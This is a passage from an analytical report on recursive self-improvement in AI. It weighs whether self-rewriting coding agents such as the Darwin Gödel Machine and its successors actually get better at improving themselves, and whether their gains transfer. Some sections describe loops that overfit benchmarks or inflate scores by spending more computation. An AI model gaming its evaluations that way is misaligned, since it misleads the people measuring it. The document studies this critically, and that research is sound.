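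Douglas Engelbart, an engineer known for the computer mouse, applied a similar idea to human organizations. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003) divides an organization's work into three activities: A is the main work, B improves how the organization does A, and C improves how it does B. *Customers.com* published his summary of the idea, "getting better at getting better", in *Doug Engelbart’s Design for Knowledge-Based Organizations* (1992). In *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and Aerospace Industry*, Engelbart (1999) recalled that he recognized the potential of interactive computers in 1951 and saw a few years later that people could also use the new capability to "improve the way we improve".

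Activity C has no benefit of its own in this scheme. Investing in it makes B more productive, and B then makes A more productive. An organization that had C but no A would be in the same position as the system that improves only its improver.

*Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century* (Engelbart and Engelbart, 1991) recommends that C concentrate on generic capabilities that help with all three activities, such as identifying needs, planning and deploying solutions, and incorporating lessons. For example, a better way to record lessons could help a flood-response agency respond to the next flood, revise its procedures, and judge which revisions were worthwhile. Such a capability is broad across levels of improvement rather than across domains, so an agency that deals only with floods can have it. A capability that helps only with responding to floods would not help the agency revise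 its procedures or judge the revisions.

Engelbart makes a stronger case for breadth as a method. People doing B usually progress by narrowing a problem, but when he was stuck on how to improve improvement, he found it generally helped to consider a broader one. His experience suggests that a broad approach may raise g(S, I) faster, but a loop that raised it slowly in one domain would still be recursive.

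### Whether improving a mind takes general intelligence

One might object that the capacity to improve is just general intelligence, and that the capacity argument wrongly treats it as a special skill. An improver has to work out why a system failed, think of a change, foresee the side effects and judge the result. Someone who could do all this for a mind could probably do many other things. Chalmers allows for the related possibility that "the best path to intelligence is through general intelligence".

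Even if an improver needs general intelligence, that intelligence doesn't necessarily have to rise. A scaffold loop with a frozen model can use the same broad knowledge in every cycle, and better tools or notes can still raise g(S, I). The system being improved also doesn't have to be a mind. An improver working on a sorting program has much less to understand than one working on a mind.

It is unclear how intelligent a system must be to improve itself or design better systems. Chalmers notes that the path to superintelligence could in principle start with a system far below the human level, as long as it had this ability. He mentions the Gödel machine as a theoretical example and evolution as an indirect one. However, he thinks people are the clearest case of a system with this ability, and that it isn't obvious whether less intelligent systems will have it. Evolution shows that variation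 and selection can produce intelligence without foresight. It is weaker evidence for recursion, which would also require evolution to have become better at producing improvements.

The objection is more convincing about how far a loop can go. A loop with a frozen model may run out of changes that the model can think of, then stall until the model's general ability rises too. Chalmers's analysis allows for this, since G and H can be "jointly self-amplifying", so that high levels of both lead to significantly higher levels of each. If the capacity to improve and general intelligence are connected in this way, both would have to rise for the recursion to continue. But the cycles before the stall would already have been recursive. How soon a loop aimed at AI research would stall depends on how much of the research needs general ability.

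### Whether a narrow recursion is important enough

Another objection is that narrow recursion lacks the importance that led people to introduce the concept. Good wrote about machines that design better machines because he thought the first ultraintelligent one would be the last invention people needed to make. Chalmers (2012) still defines an intelligence explosion in *The singularity* as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. A loop that keeps getting better at revising poetry prompts seems to have little to do with either idea.

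A loop can be recursive without being explosive, just as a nuclear reactor can sustain a chain reaction without exploding. A loop's importance depends on how long the gains continue and what other abilities they raise. If importance were part of the definition, nobody could tell whether a loop was recursive until they knew its consequences.

A narrow improver could also have broad effects through the systems it builds. Chalmers points out that G need only be correlated with the capacity to create systems that have H, not with H itself. In his example, skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might enable the system to create happy ones. Similarly, an improver could know nothing about medicine and still build systems that are excellent at it. This is one reason to take a narrow loop more seriously when its domain is AI research.

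The objection does identify a way people may misuse the evidence. Chalmers expects any intelligence explosion involving AI systems with limited capacities to be "correspondingly limited". A rise in g(S, I) for poetry prompts shows that one improver got better in one small domain. It doesn't establish even premise (i), which requires proportionate gains over many generations. Anyone who cites such a loop as a sign of a coming intelligence explosion also needs evidence for premise (ii), that other capacities will rise with the one that feeds back.

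## When a coding score stands in for the capacity to improve

Measuring g(S, I) directly is expensive because researchers must score every version each improver produces. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, scoring one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so scoring ten versions from each of two improvers would have cost about $7,000. Self-rewriting coding agents usually rely on a cheaper measure, their own score on a coding benchmark.

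The reasoning is that an agent made of code edits itself by writing code, so a better coder should also be a better improver. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a key assumption of their work. It depends on three premises:

1. Changing the agent's own scaffold takes coding skill.
2. The benchmark measures the coding skill that those changes take.
3. No other skill, such as diagnosing failures or choosing what to change, limits how good the changes are.

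Self-editing almost certainly takes coding skill when the agent's tools and prompts are Python files. SWE-bench is a fairly close test of that skill, since its tasks, like self-edits, change an existing Python project. Polyglot is a looser match because most of its solutions start from scratch. The premise about other skills is the most doubtful, since a programmer can be excellent at carrying out feature requests without knowing which features to request.

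### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In each iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine, software outside the agents samples a parent from the archive of versions kept so far, and the parent adds one feature to its own code. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, chooses the feature. It reads the parent's code and the log from a task the parent failed, then describes one general improvement in the style of a GitHub issue.

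The sampling rule gives an agent with score α and n working children the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to w. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be picked. The second factor spreads the attempts around, but it ignores how well the children did. The agent's own score is therefore the only sign of promise in the rule, which is where the stand-in assumption enters the design.

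The agents can rewrite their own code, but they can't change the sampling rule, the archive or the instructions that o1 receives. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used o1 for the diagnosis because they found it reasoned better than the other models available. They see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agents diagnose themselves. But in the system they tested, o1 comes up with the changes, and an agent's coding skill affects only how well it carries them out.

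On the Polyglot benchmark, a small model, o3-mini, attempted the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the self-edits. A scaffold that suited o3-mini could therefore earn a high score without helping Claude much with the self-edits.

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

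The full Polyglot figure is the better measure of the task gain, because choosing the top scorer among many agents on 50 tasks favors lucky ones. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates that if a loop tests 99 useless changes, and the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 versions will appear to beat the original by about 2.5 standard deviations. For an agent that solves 14 percent of 50 tasks, one standard deviation is at most about 5 points, so luck alone could produce an apparent gain of up to 12 points. The 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark is harder to attribute to luck, since most of those tasks weren't used in the search.

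### What the fixed-improver control supports

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed or replaced. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the share of new agents in the SWE-bench runs that could still edit code.

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset | New agents that can edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
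| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 | not reported |

In the second version, the starting agent made all the changes, whichever agent the software had picked as the parent. Scores rose in the early iterations, then the gains tapered off. The full system finished 11 points higher than this version on SWE-bench and 10 points higher on Polyglot. Luck probably doesn't explain the Polyglot difference, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

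This control supports the claim that letting the improver change helps over a whole run, and gives some support to the premise that coding skill matters for self-editing. The share of new agents that can still edit code seems to be more direct evidence for that premise, because an agent that breaks its own editing tools has made a coding mistake. But the share was also 32.5 percent in the run without an archive, where the agents did edit themselves, so self-editing alone didn't produce the higher figure.

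Like other comparisons with a frozen improver, the control can't show that a later improver would improve the same system more than the starting agent would, because the two runs soon edit different agents. Comparing improvers on agents with equal scores wouldn't solve this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives the example of two systems that both score zero, where any improver adds an average of 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver worked on the first system and a later one on the second, an observer might conclude that the improver had become better by 0.7, when it hadn't changed.

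The full system also cost more to run on SWE-bench, about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for the control. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. That may be a good reason to use the full system, but it doesn't show how much of the 11 points came from better improvers and how much from extra spending.

The other results in the table are a first hint that scores are an imperfect guide. Always editing the highest-scoring agent did about as well as keeping the improver fixed, and much worse than sometimes picking weaker agents. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best final agent scored lower than their own parents, so a loop that discarded every version that scored below its parent would have lost that lineage.

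### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system in which the best-performing agent so far always makes the next edit. That agent looks through the archive, decides what to improve and makes the change itself. Better diagnosis can therefore improve later rounds of self-improvement, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's separate diagnosis step prevents.

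"Best" refers to a mixture of benchmark score p (from 0 to 1), cost c in dollars per problem and time t in seconds:

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300))

An agent that times out on a problem loses half its U for that problem. Suppose one agent scores 0.5 at $2 and 120 seconds per problem, and another scores 0.6 at $5 and 200 seconds. The first has a U of 0.60 and the second about 0.51, so the weaker coder would make the next edit. Users may well prefer cheap, fast agents, but there is no obvious reason why such agents should be better at redesigning agents.

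Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, the score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17 percent to a peak of 53 percent, with a drop to 27 percent just before the peak. The version that reached 53 percent had also improved on a file-editing test, from 82 to 94 percent. But its scores had barely changed on LiveCodeBench, which uses competition-style programming problems (65 to 67 percent), and on a test of finding where a project defines a given name (35 to 34 percent). These results make it harder to treat coding skill as a single quantity that any coding benchmark measures. Of the four tests, file editing is probably the closest to what a self-edit requires, and its score had the least room to rise.

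Robeyns and colleagues hoped that gains in coding would compound because the improved agent makes the next change. Their experiments don't include a run with a fixed improver, so the rise from 17 to 53 percent is evidence only that the agent got better at the task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed their highest-scorer version to imitate the selection rule Robeyns and colleagues used, and it scored within a point or two of their fixed-improver run on both benchmarks.

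### Agents and their descendants

If a coding score were a good stand-in for the capacity to improve, high-scoring agents would tend to have the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak connection. They call the gap the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch" and built a system that chooses parents by their descendants' results.

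Their measure borrows the biological term "clade", meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], with a′ ranging over a and all its descendants

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E is an average over the ways the rest of the search could go. This form assumes that the search correctly identifies the best agent at the end. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, knowing the true CMP would be enough to act as a Gödel machine would. In that setting, only the final agent's score counts, each self-edit uses one unit of budget, and proofs use none.

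Nobody knows the true CMP in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far. It divides the number of tasks that the agent and its descendants have passed by the number they have attempted. For example, suppose agents P and Q have two children each, and every agent has attempted 50 tasks:

| | Own passes | First child | Second child | Pooled result |
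|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25 | 20 | 21 | 66 of 150 (44 percent) |
| Q | 15 | 24 | 30 | 69 of 150 (46 percent) |

P codes better than Q, but both of P's children are worse than P. Q codes poorly, but its children are much better, and one has the highest score of all six agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be about four times as likely to pick P as to pick Q, because P scores higher and they have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would slightly favor Q. It also gives more tests to agents that are doing well, which moves the pooled result toward the best member of the clade. For example, if Q's second child attempted another 100 tasks and passed 60, Q's estimate would rise to 52 percent.

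To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues ran all three systems and recorded the highest score among each agent's descendants. They then correlated that score with the measure each system uses to choose parents, which is the agent's own score in the two older systems and the pooled estimate in the new one. To avoid circularity, they excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from the pooled estimate. The weighted correlations give more weight to agents with more test results.

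| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (Self-Improving Coding Agent) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Pooled estimate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score accounts for only about 8 to 20 percent of the variation in its best descendant's score, based on the squared weighted correlations. Part of this weak relationship may be due to noise, since both scores are estimates from a limited number of tests. The guides are also harder to compare than they appear because each row comes from a different search with different agents. On SWE-bench, the pooled estimate has only a small advantage without the weighting.

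Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that good coders are good improvers. Children inherit nearly all of their parent's code, so a high scorer will tend to have high-scoring children even if its edits achieve nothing. CMP has the same limitation as a measure of g(S, I). An agent that scores 60 percent and damages every copy of itself still has a CMP of at least 60 percent, because the clade includes the agent. An agent that scores 20 percent and produces a child that scores 45 percent may have a lower CMP, although its edit added 25 points. Wang and colleagues designed CMP for deciding where to search next, and it is useful for that, but it combines the quality of the starting system with the skill of the improver.

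The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored highest when all three systems began with the same agent and had 800 test attempts each. Its final agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7 percent), two more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's (53.3 percent). The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which ran into repeated errors partway through, scored 50.0 percent. On Polyglot the scores were 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 percent, in the same order. The savings in computing time were larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, although some of that saving came from running edits and tests in parallel.

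A longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on 207 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, leaving out those that also appear in Verified. The score rose modestly, from 34.8 to 40.1 percent, slightly above the 39.6 percent that SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold, achieved with the same model. None of these results shows whether later agents in the search were better at making improvements than earlier ones.

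### What has followed

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and reached 50.0 percent after 80 iterations. Wang and colleagues started their longer search at 53.2 percent, which GPT-5 mini scored in a bare scaffold whose only tool ran commands. The newer model therefore started higher with almost no scaffold, although the two scores come from different selections of tasks.

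Later designs often change parts that the original loop kept fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instruction step was its bottleneck, and they let the agents rewrite that step. Over five runs on Polyglot, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. They describe this gain as comparable to the original system's, so the coding results don't show that the fixed step was limiting it.

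The evidence for a bottleneck is stronger outside coding. When the original system evolved an agent to predict whether a conference would accept a paper, the agent's median test score was 0. After people customized the instruction step for that task, the median was 0.59. The code-editing parts hadn't changed, so the old instructions must have been the obstacle. But agents evolved by the customized version had little success improving agents in a new field, mathematics grading.

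*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticizes another part of the design, in which each self-edit typically draws on one agent's attempt at one task. To improve diagnosis, it bases edits on comparisons between several attempts. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes it, adds a reviewer agent that gives early feedback on each Polyglot task and evolves along with the coding agent. Ren and colleagues also describe Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. All of these are still coding agents, so what their scores measure is still an open question.

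### When a coding score is evidence of an improver gain

A higher coding score is good evidence of a task gain if the improvement carries over to held-out tasks. For it to also be evidence of an improver gain, the agent that took the test must make the self-edits with the same model and tools, and those edits must use the feature that raised the score. A tool for editing single lines meets the last condition, but a prompt with advice about one popular web framework probably doesn't.

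The score is also more informative when poor coding limits the loop. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-improver run, about two thirds of the new agents could no longer edit code, so a better coder could have achieved much more with the same suggestions from o1. If an agent already carried out every suggestion flawlessly, better coding would not help it edit itself. Its benchmark score might keep rising while g(S, I) stayed the same, because the suggestions would be no better.

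To check whether the score can stand in for the capacity to improve in a particular system, researchers could take ten agents with different scores from one archive, have each edit the same starting agent several times on the same budget, and test the results on held-out tasks. If the high scorers produced better versions, the score would be a reasonable substitute for g(S, I) among other agents of that design. The correlations that Wang and colleagues report can't settle this because each of their agents edited itself, so the starting points differed.

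*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a small comparison of improvers by the developers of a system called MetaRSI. They made two copies of one system and gave each to a different improver with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points, and the updated one added 7.2. This is direct evidence that the updated improver is better at improving systems, and it doesn't depend on how well either improver scores on a coding benchmark.

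## Whether discovered scaffolds work with other models, languages and benchmarks

A loop that keeps changes that raise a scaffold's score may find a better way of working, such as an editing tool that changes one line at a time. It may also fit the scaffold to the quirks of one benchmark or model. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark only partly distinguish these cases, because they share its format and grading. Researchers therefore freeze the finished scaffold and test it with a different model, programming language or benchmark, where only a better way of working should still help.

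### Other models

Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the best agent from each of their two main Darwin Gödel Machine runs and replaced the model that had attempted the tasks during the search. The table compares these agents with the starting agent. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, and gains are in percentage points.

| Scaffold evolved on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain |
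|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |

The SWE-bench scaffold works with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from it than the model used in the search did. With the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, probably because the crude editing tool limited both models.

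The Polyglot results are much weaker. The o3-mini model solved 37 more of the 225 tasks, but each Claude model solved only about 3 more, a gain that chance could easily produce. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude from these results that the improvements generalize across models, but the scaffold may have corrected weaknesses that o3-mini has and the Claude models don't.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the first and last agents from their main run with three models: Gemini 3 Flash, which had done the tasks during the search, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They used ALE-Bench, a set of optimization problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. On ALE-Bench, the last agent outscored the first with all three models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 points with the last agent's scaffold, while Fable 5, a far more expensive model, scored 1,796 with the original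 one.

Part of the ALE-Bench gain comes from fixing a fault in the starting agent. That agent puts its whole history into each prompt, and 48 of its runs on this benchmark ended early because the prompt outgrew the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The last agent uses short summaries instead and never hit the limit. This improvement would matter less for a model with a longer context window.

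The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller. With Fable 5, the strongest model on that benchmark, the two agents scored within one standard error of each other, so the new scaffold made no detectable difference. A strong model may already do on its own what a weaker one does only with the scaffold. If so, some discovered gains will disappear as models improve. The SWE-bench result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a counterexample, since a stronger model can also make better use of a good tool.

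*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) reports the most consistent transfer across models. Its best agent beat the starting agent on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot with every GPT and Claude model tested. The method resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it picks two parents at a time and lets each read the other's code changes and task logs before editing itself. It reached 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3 percent on Polyglot, compared with 56.7 and 68.3 percent for a version without sharing that produced about as many agents.

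Those comparisons are cleaner than the main result, a rise from 20.0 to 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, because Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 20 of that run's 30 iterations. The change of model may account for some of the rise. They attribute the transfer to the loop's changes being mainly to workflow and tools rather than to prompts suited to one model. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine also changed tools and workflow, and its Polyglot agent gained almost nothing with Claude.

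Two other studies from 2026 found smaller gains with new models. *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) evolved a scaffold with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview and tested it on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each task was attempted three times, for 267 attempts in total. With DeepSeek, the evolved scaffold had 13 more successes than the starting scaffold. The gain was 9 successes with MiniMax-2.5 and 6 with GLM-5.2.

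The other study, by Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They evolved a scaffold with Gemini 3.5 Flash on a later version of the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and then ran it with a much weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite:

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points | Gain relative to start | Share of failures removed |
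|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.6 | 78.7 | 14.1 | 22% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 11.2 | 14.6 | 3.4 | 30% | 4% |

The weaker model gained more relative to its starting score but far less by the other two measures. Xia and colleagues conclude that the scaffold's mechanisms don't depend on the ability of the model used in the search. But 3.4 points, or about three tasks out of 89, is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

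### Other programming languages

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on only the Python tasks in Polyglot, then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did slightly better on Python than the agent evolved on all the languages. On the other languages it did somewhat worse than that agent, but still clearly outperformed both the starting agent and the coding assistant aider.

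Working in other programming languages is a fairly easy test for a scaffold to pass. The frozen model supplies the knowledge of C++ or Rust, and a tool that displays selected lines of a file works in any language. The gain would disappear only if the loop had built something specific to Python into the scaffold, such as a command that runs Python's own testing program. The result rules out that kind of overfitting, but it provides little evidence about whether the gain extends to a different kind of task.

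### Other benchmarks

A change of benchmark is a harder test because the tasks themselves differ. One way to measure transfer is to divide a transferred scaffold's gain on the new benchmark by the gain of a scaffold evolved on that benchmark. This surviving share is 100 percent if both scaffolds help equally and zero if the transferred one doesn't help.

The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, and the best agent from its Polyglot run scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench. With the starting and native scores from the first table, the surviving shares are:

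SWE-bench to Polyglot: (28.9 − 14.2) / (30.7 − 14.2) = 14.7 / 16.5 ≈ 89 percent

Polyglot to SWE-bench: (24.5 − 20.0) / (50.0 − 20.0) = 4.5 / 30.0 = 15 percent

An obvious explanation is that repairing large projects requires more from a scaffold than Polyglot's exercises do. Tools built for large repairs would also help with the exercises, but a loop that uses only single-file exercises offers little reward for developing tools to search a project.

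However, the model seems to have changed along with the benchmark. The starting score of 14.2 percent on Polyglot must be from o3-mini, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0 percent there in the same scaffold. The 20.0 percent on SWE-bench is from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the loop selected the Polyglot agent for its results with o3-mini, but the agent appears to have run on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With that model, it gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench but only 1.3 on Polyglot. The low share may therefore be due to the change of model as much as the change of benchmark. Running the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench with o3-mini would help to separate the two effects.

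The 89 and 15 percent shares are also imprecise. A score of 24.5 percent is 49 of 200 tasks, and with that many tasks, chance alone typically moves the difference between two scores by about 4 points. The 30-point native gain on SWE-bench is probably too high because it includes tasks that guided the search, which would make the 15 percent too low. The Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark, most of which the search never used. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that did guide the search, the native gain was 24 points, and using that gain instead would lower the 89 percent to 61 percent.

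Wu and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they used the same model throughout. They also evolved their scaffolds on new tasks built from outside sources rather than on the benchmarks, and removed tasks that closely resembled benchmark problems. They evolved one scaffold on 120 terminal tasks and another on 120 tasks that involved repairing software projects.

| Scaffold evolved on | Tested on | Gain in points | Gain of the native scaffold | Surviving share |
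|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 2.40 | 3.00 | 80% |
| Software-project tasks | TerminalBench 2.0 | 1.87 | 4.86 | 38% |

Transfer is again uneven, but this time the scaffold evolved on software projects transfers poorly, so SWE-bench-style tasks don't always produce scaffolds that transfer better. In both studies, scaffolds may transfer better from more varied or demanding work to simpler work, since repairing a project is only one of many things people do at a terminal. Two pairs of benchmarks are too few to establish this. The 38 percent is also based on only 5 extra successes in 267 attempts, compared with 13 for the native scaffold, and the number of tasks solved on all three attempts didn't rise.

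The Huxley-Gödel Machine's move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Lite is a weaker test, because both are selections from the same older benchmark.

### Why gains shrink away from the original benchmark

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which loops tuned on one set of tasks transferred only partly to unseen ones. Xia and colleagues explain that each cycle tests its candidates on the same limited set of tasks, so the loop has many chances to overfit to those tasks instead of improving at the work in general. A change can survive because it encodes something specific to the benchmark, because it scored well by chance, or because it adds steps that raise the score by using more computation.

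Xia and colleagues compared their own loop with four existing ones. All five started from the same scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the frozen model, and evolved it on 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. The researchers then tested the evolved scaffolds on 40 held-out Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work. The table shows each evolved scaffold's gain over the starting scaffold in points, with the three other benchmarks averaged.

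| Loop | Harvey LAB, search tasks | Harvey LAB, held-out tasks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

All five loops produced scaffolds that improved results on the held-out legal tasks, but two of these scaffolds did worse on the other benchmarks than the one they started from. Held-out tasks can show whether a scaffold has memorized particular problems, but not whether it is fitted to the style of the whole benchmark.

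RRSI lets the loop edit any part of the scaffold but restricts how it uses the scores. It limits the number of separate edits in each proposal and lowers that limit as the run goes on. Before testing, a critic rejects edits that mention particular tasks, names or answers. A candidate can't replace the current scaffold if it scores below the best so far by more than the usual variation between runs.

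A further rule applies to cost. Let ΔS be the gain in score and ΔC the fractional increase in the amount of text the model processes. When the gain is larger than chance variation, the loop accepts the change only if

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where β₀ is the cost increase it tolerates for a negligible gain, and β₁ sets how much more it allows as the gain grows. The loop also marks components for removal if they have stopped producing gains.

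When Xia and colleagues switched these restrictions off, the gain on the search tasks rose from 1.1 to 3.4 points, but the average gain on the other benchmarks fell from 4.0 to 0.6. The number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used per attempt rose from 2.42 million to 3.80 million. Even with the restrictions on, the scaffold used 55 percent more tokens than the starting scaffold, which used 1.56 million. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that extra computation accounts for part of the gain.

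In coding, the restricted loop still lost much of its gain on a new benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.8, a scaffold evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 gained 6.0 points there and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were 14.1 and 2.2, so the gain on Terminal-Bench was more than twice as large but the gain on SWE-bench Verified was only 0.4 points larger. Surviving shares can't be calculated from these results because nobody evolved a scaffold on SWE-bench for comparison. SWE-bench Verified also left little room for improvement, since the starting scaffold with Opus 4.8 already scored 82.0 percent and OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in about 16 percent of the problems.

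Results were better in engineering design, where a scaffold evolved on one benchmark gained 4.9 points on that benchmark and 4.3 on another. Both benchmarks use simulations and fixed tests for grading, so the scaffold can't have gained by writing in a style that a language model judge prefers. Such a style may explain some of the gains on professional work.

Wu and colleagues limit each edit to one of five scaffold modules, such as tool use or the handling of past conversation. They evolve the modules separately, then combine them. The combined scaffold raised the score on TerminalBench 2.0 from 47.57 to 52.43 percent. When they let the loop edit everything at once on a matched budget, the score fell from the original 47.57 to 46.44 percent. In a version that kept the modules but evolved them jointly, it fell to 44.19 percent. Since the loop never saw the benchmark's tasks, these declines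 suggest that unrestricted edits fitted the tasks used in the search at the expense of others.

### What a portable scaffold leaves open

In all these tests, researchers count the tasks a finished scaffold completes and don't ask it to improve another system. A scaffold that helped with every model, language and coding benchmark would therefore show a general task gain within software, but g(S, I), the gain an improver produces from a given start, might not have risen.

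Whether a portable scaffold is likely to be better at making improvements depends on the design of the loop. In *RRSI*, a separate proposer writes the edits, so a better task scaffold doesn't directly improve the proposals. In *ModularRSI*, the agent under revision also analyzes the logs and edits the code. Better handling of long histories might help it with both this work and its benchmark tasks, but its scores measure only the tasks.

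One experiment by Weng and colleagues comes closer to measuring improvement itself. They inserted bugs into an agent's scaffold and counted the iterations the loop needed to repair them. Over five trials, repairs took an average of 1.4 iterations when the faulty agent could learn from a healthy one and 5.0 when it worked alone. Sharing experience therefore sped up repairs, but the experiment compared two designs, not an earlier and a later improver within one loop.

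## Whether training on one domain raises ability in others

When a loop retrains the model instead of rewriting its scaffold, training on code might also improve the model at mathematics or law, because the model uses the same weights for all three. If gains reliably spread to other domains, a loop with a narrow training signal could still meet the general-gain criterion.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

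Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is one reason to expect gains to spread. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings. The median correlation is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks. Psychologists see the same pattern in human test scores and summarize it with a common factor called g.

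The Epoch Capabilities Index does something similar for models, using 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As C rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, where α is 0.08, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from the available scores, which lets it compare models that took different tests.

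C is the only quantity in the formula that describes the model, so the index treats ability as a single number. A single number fits the data fairly well, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

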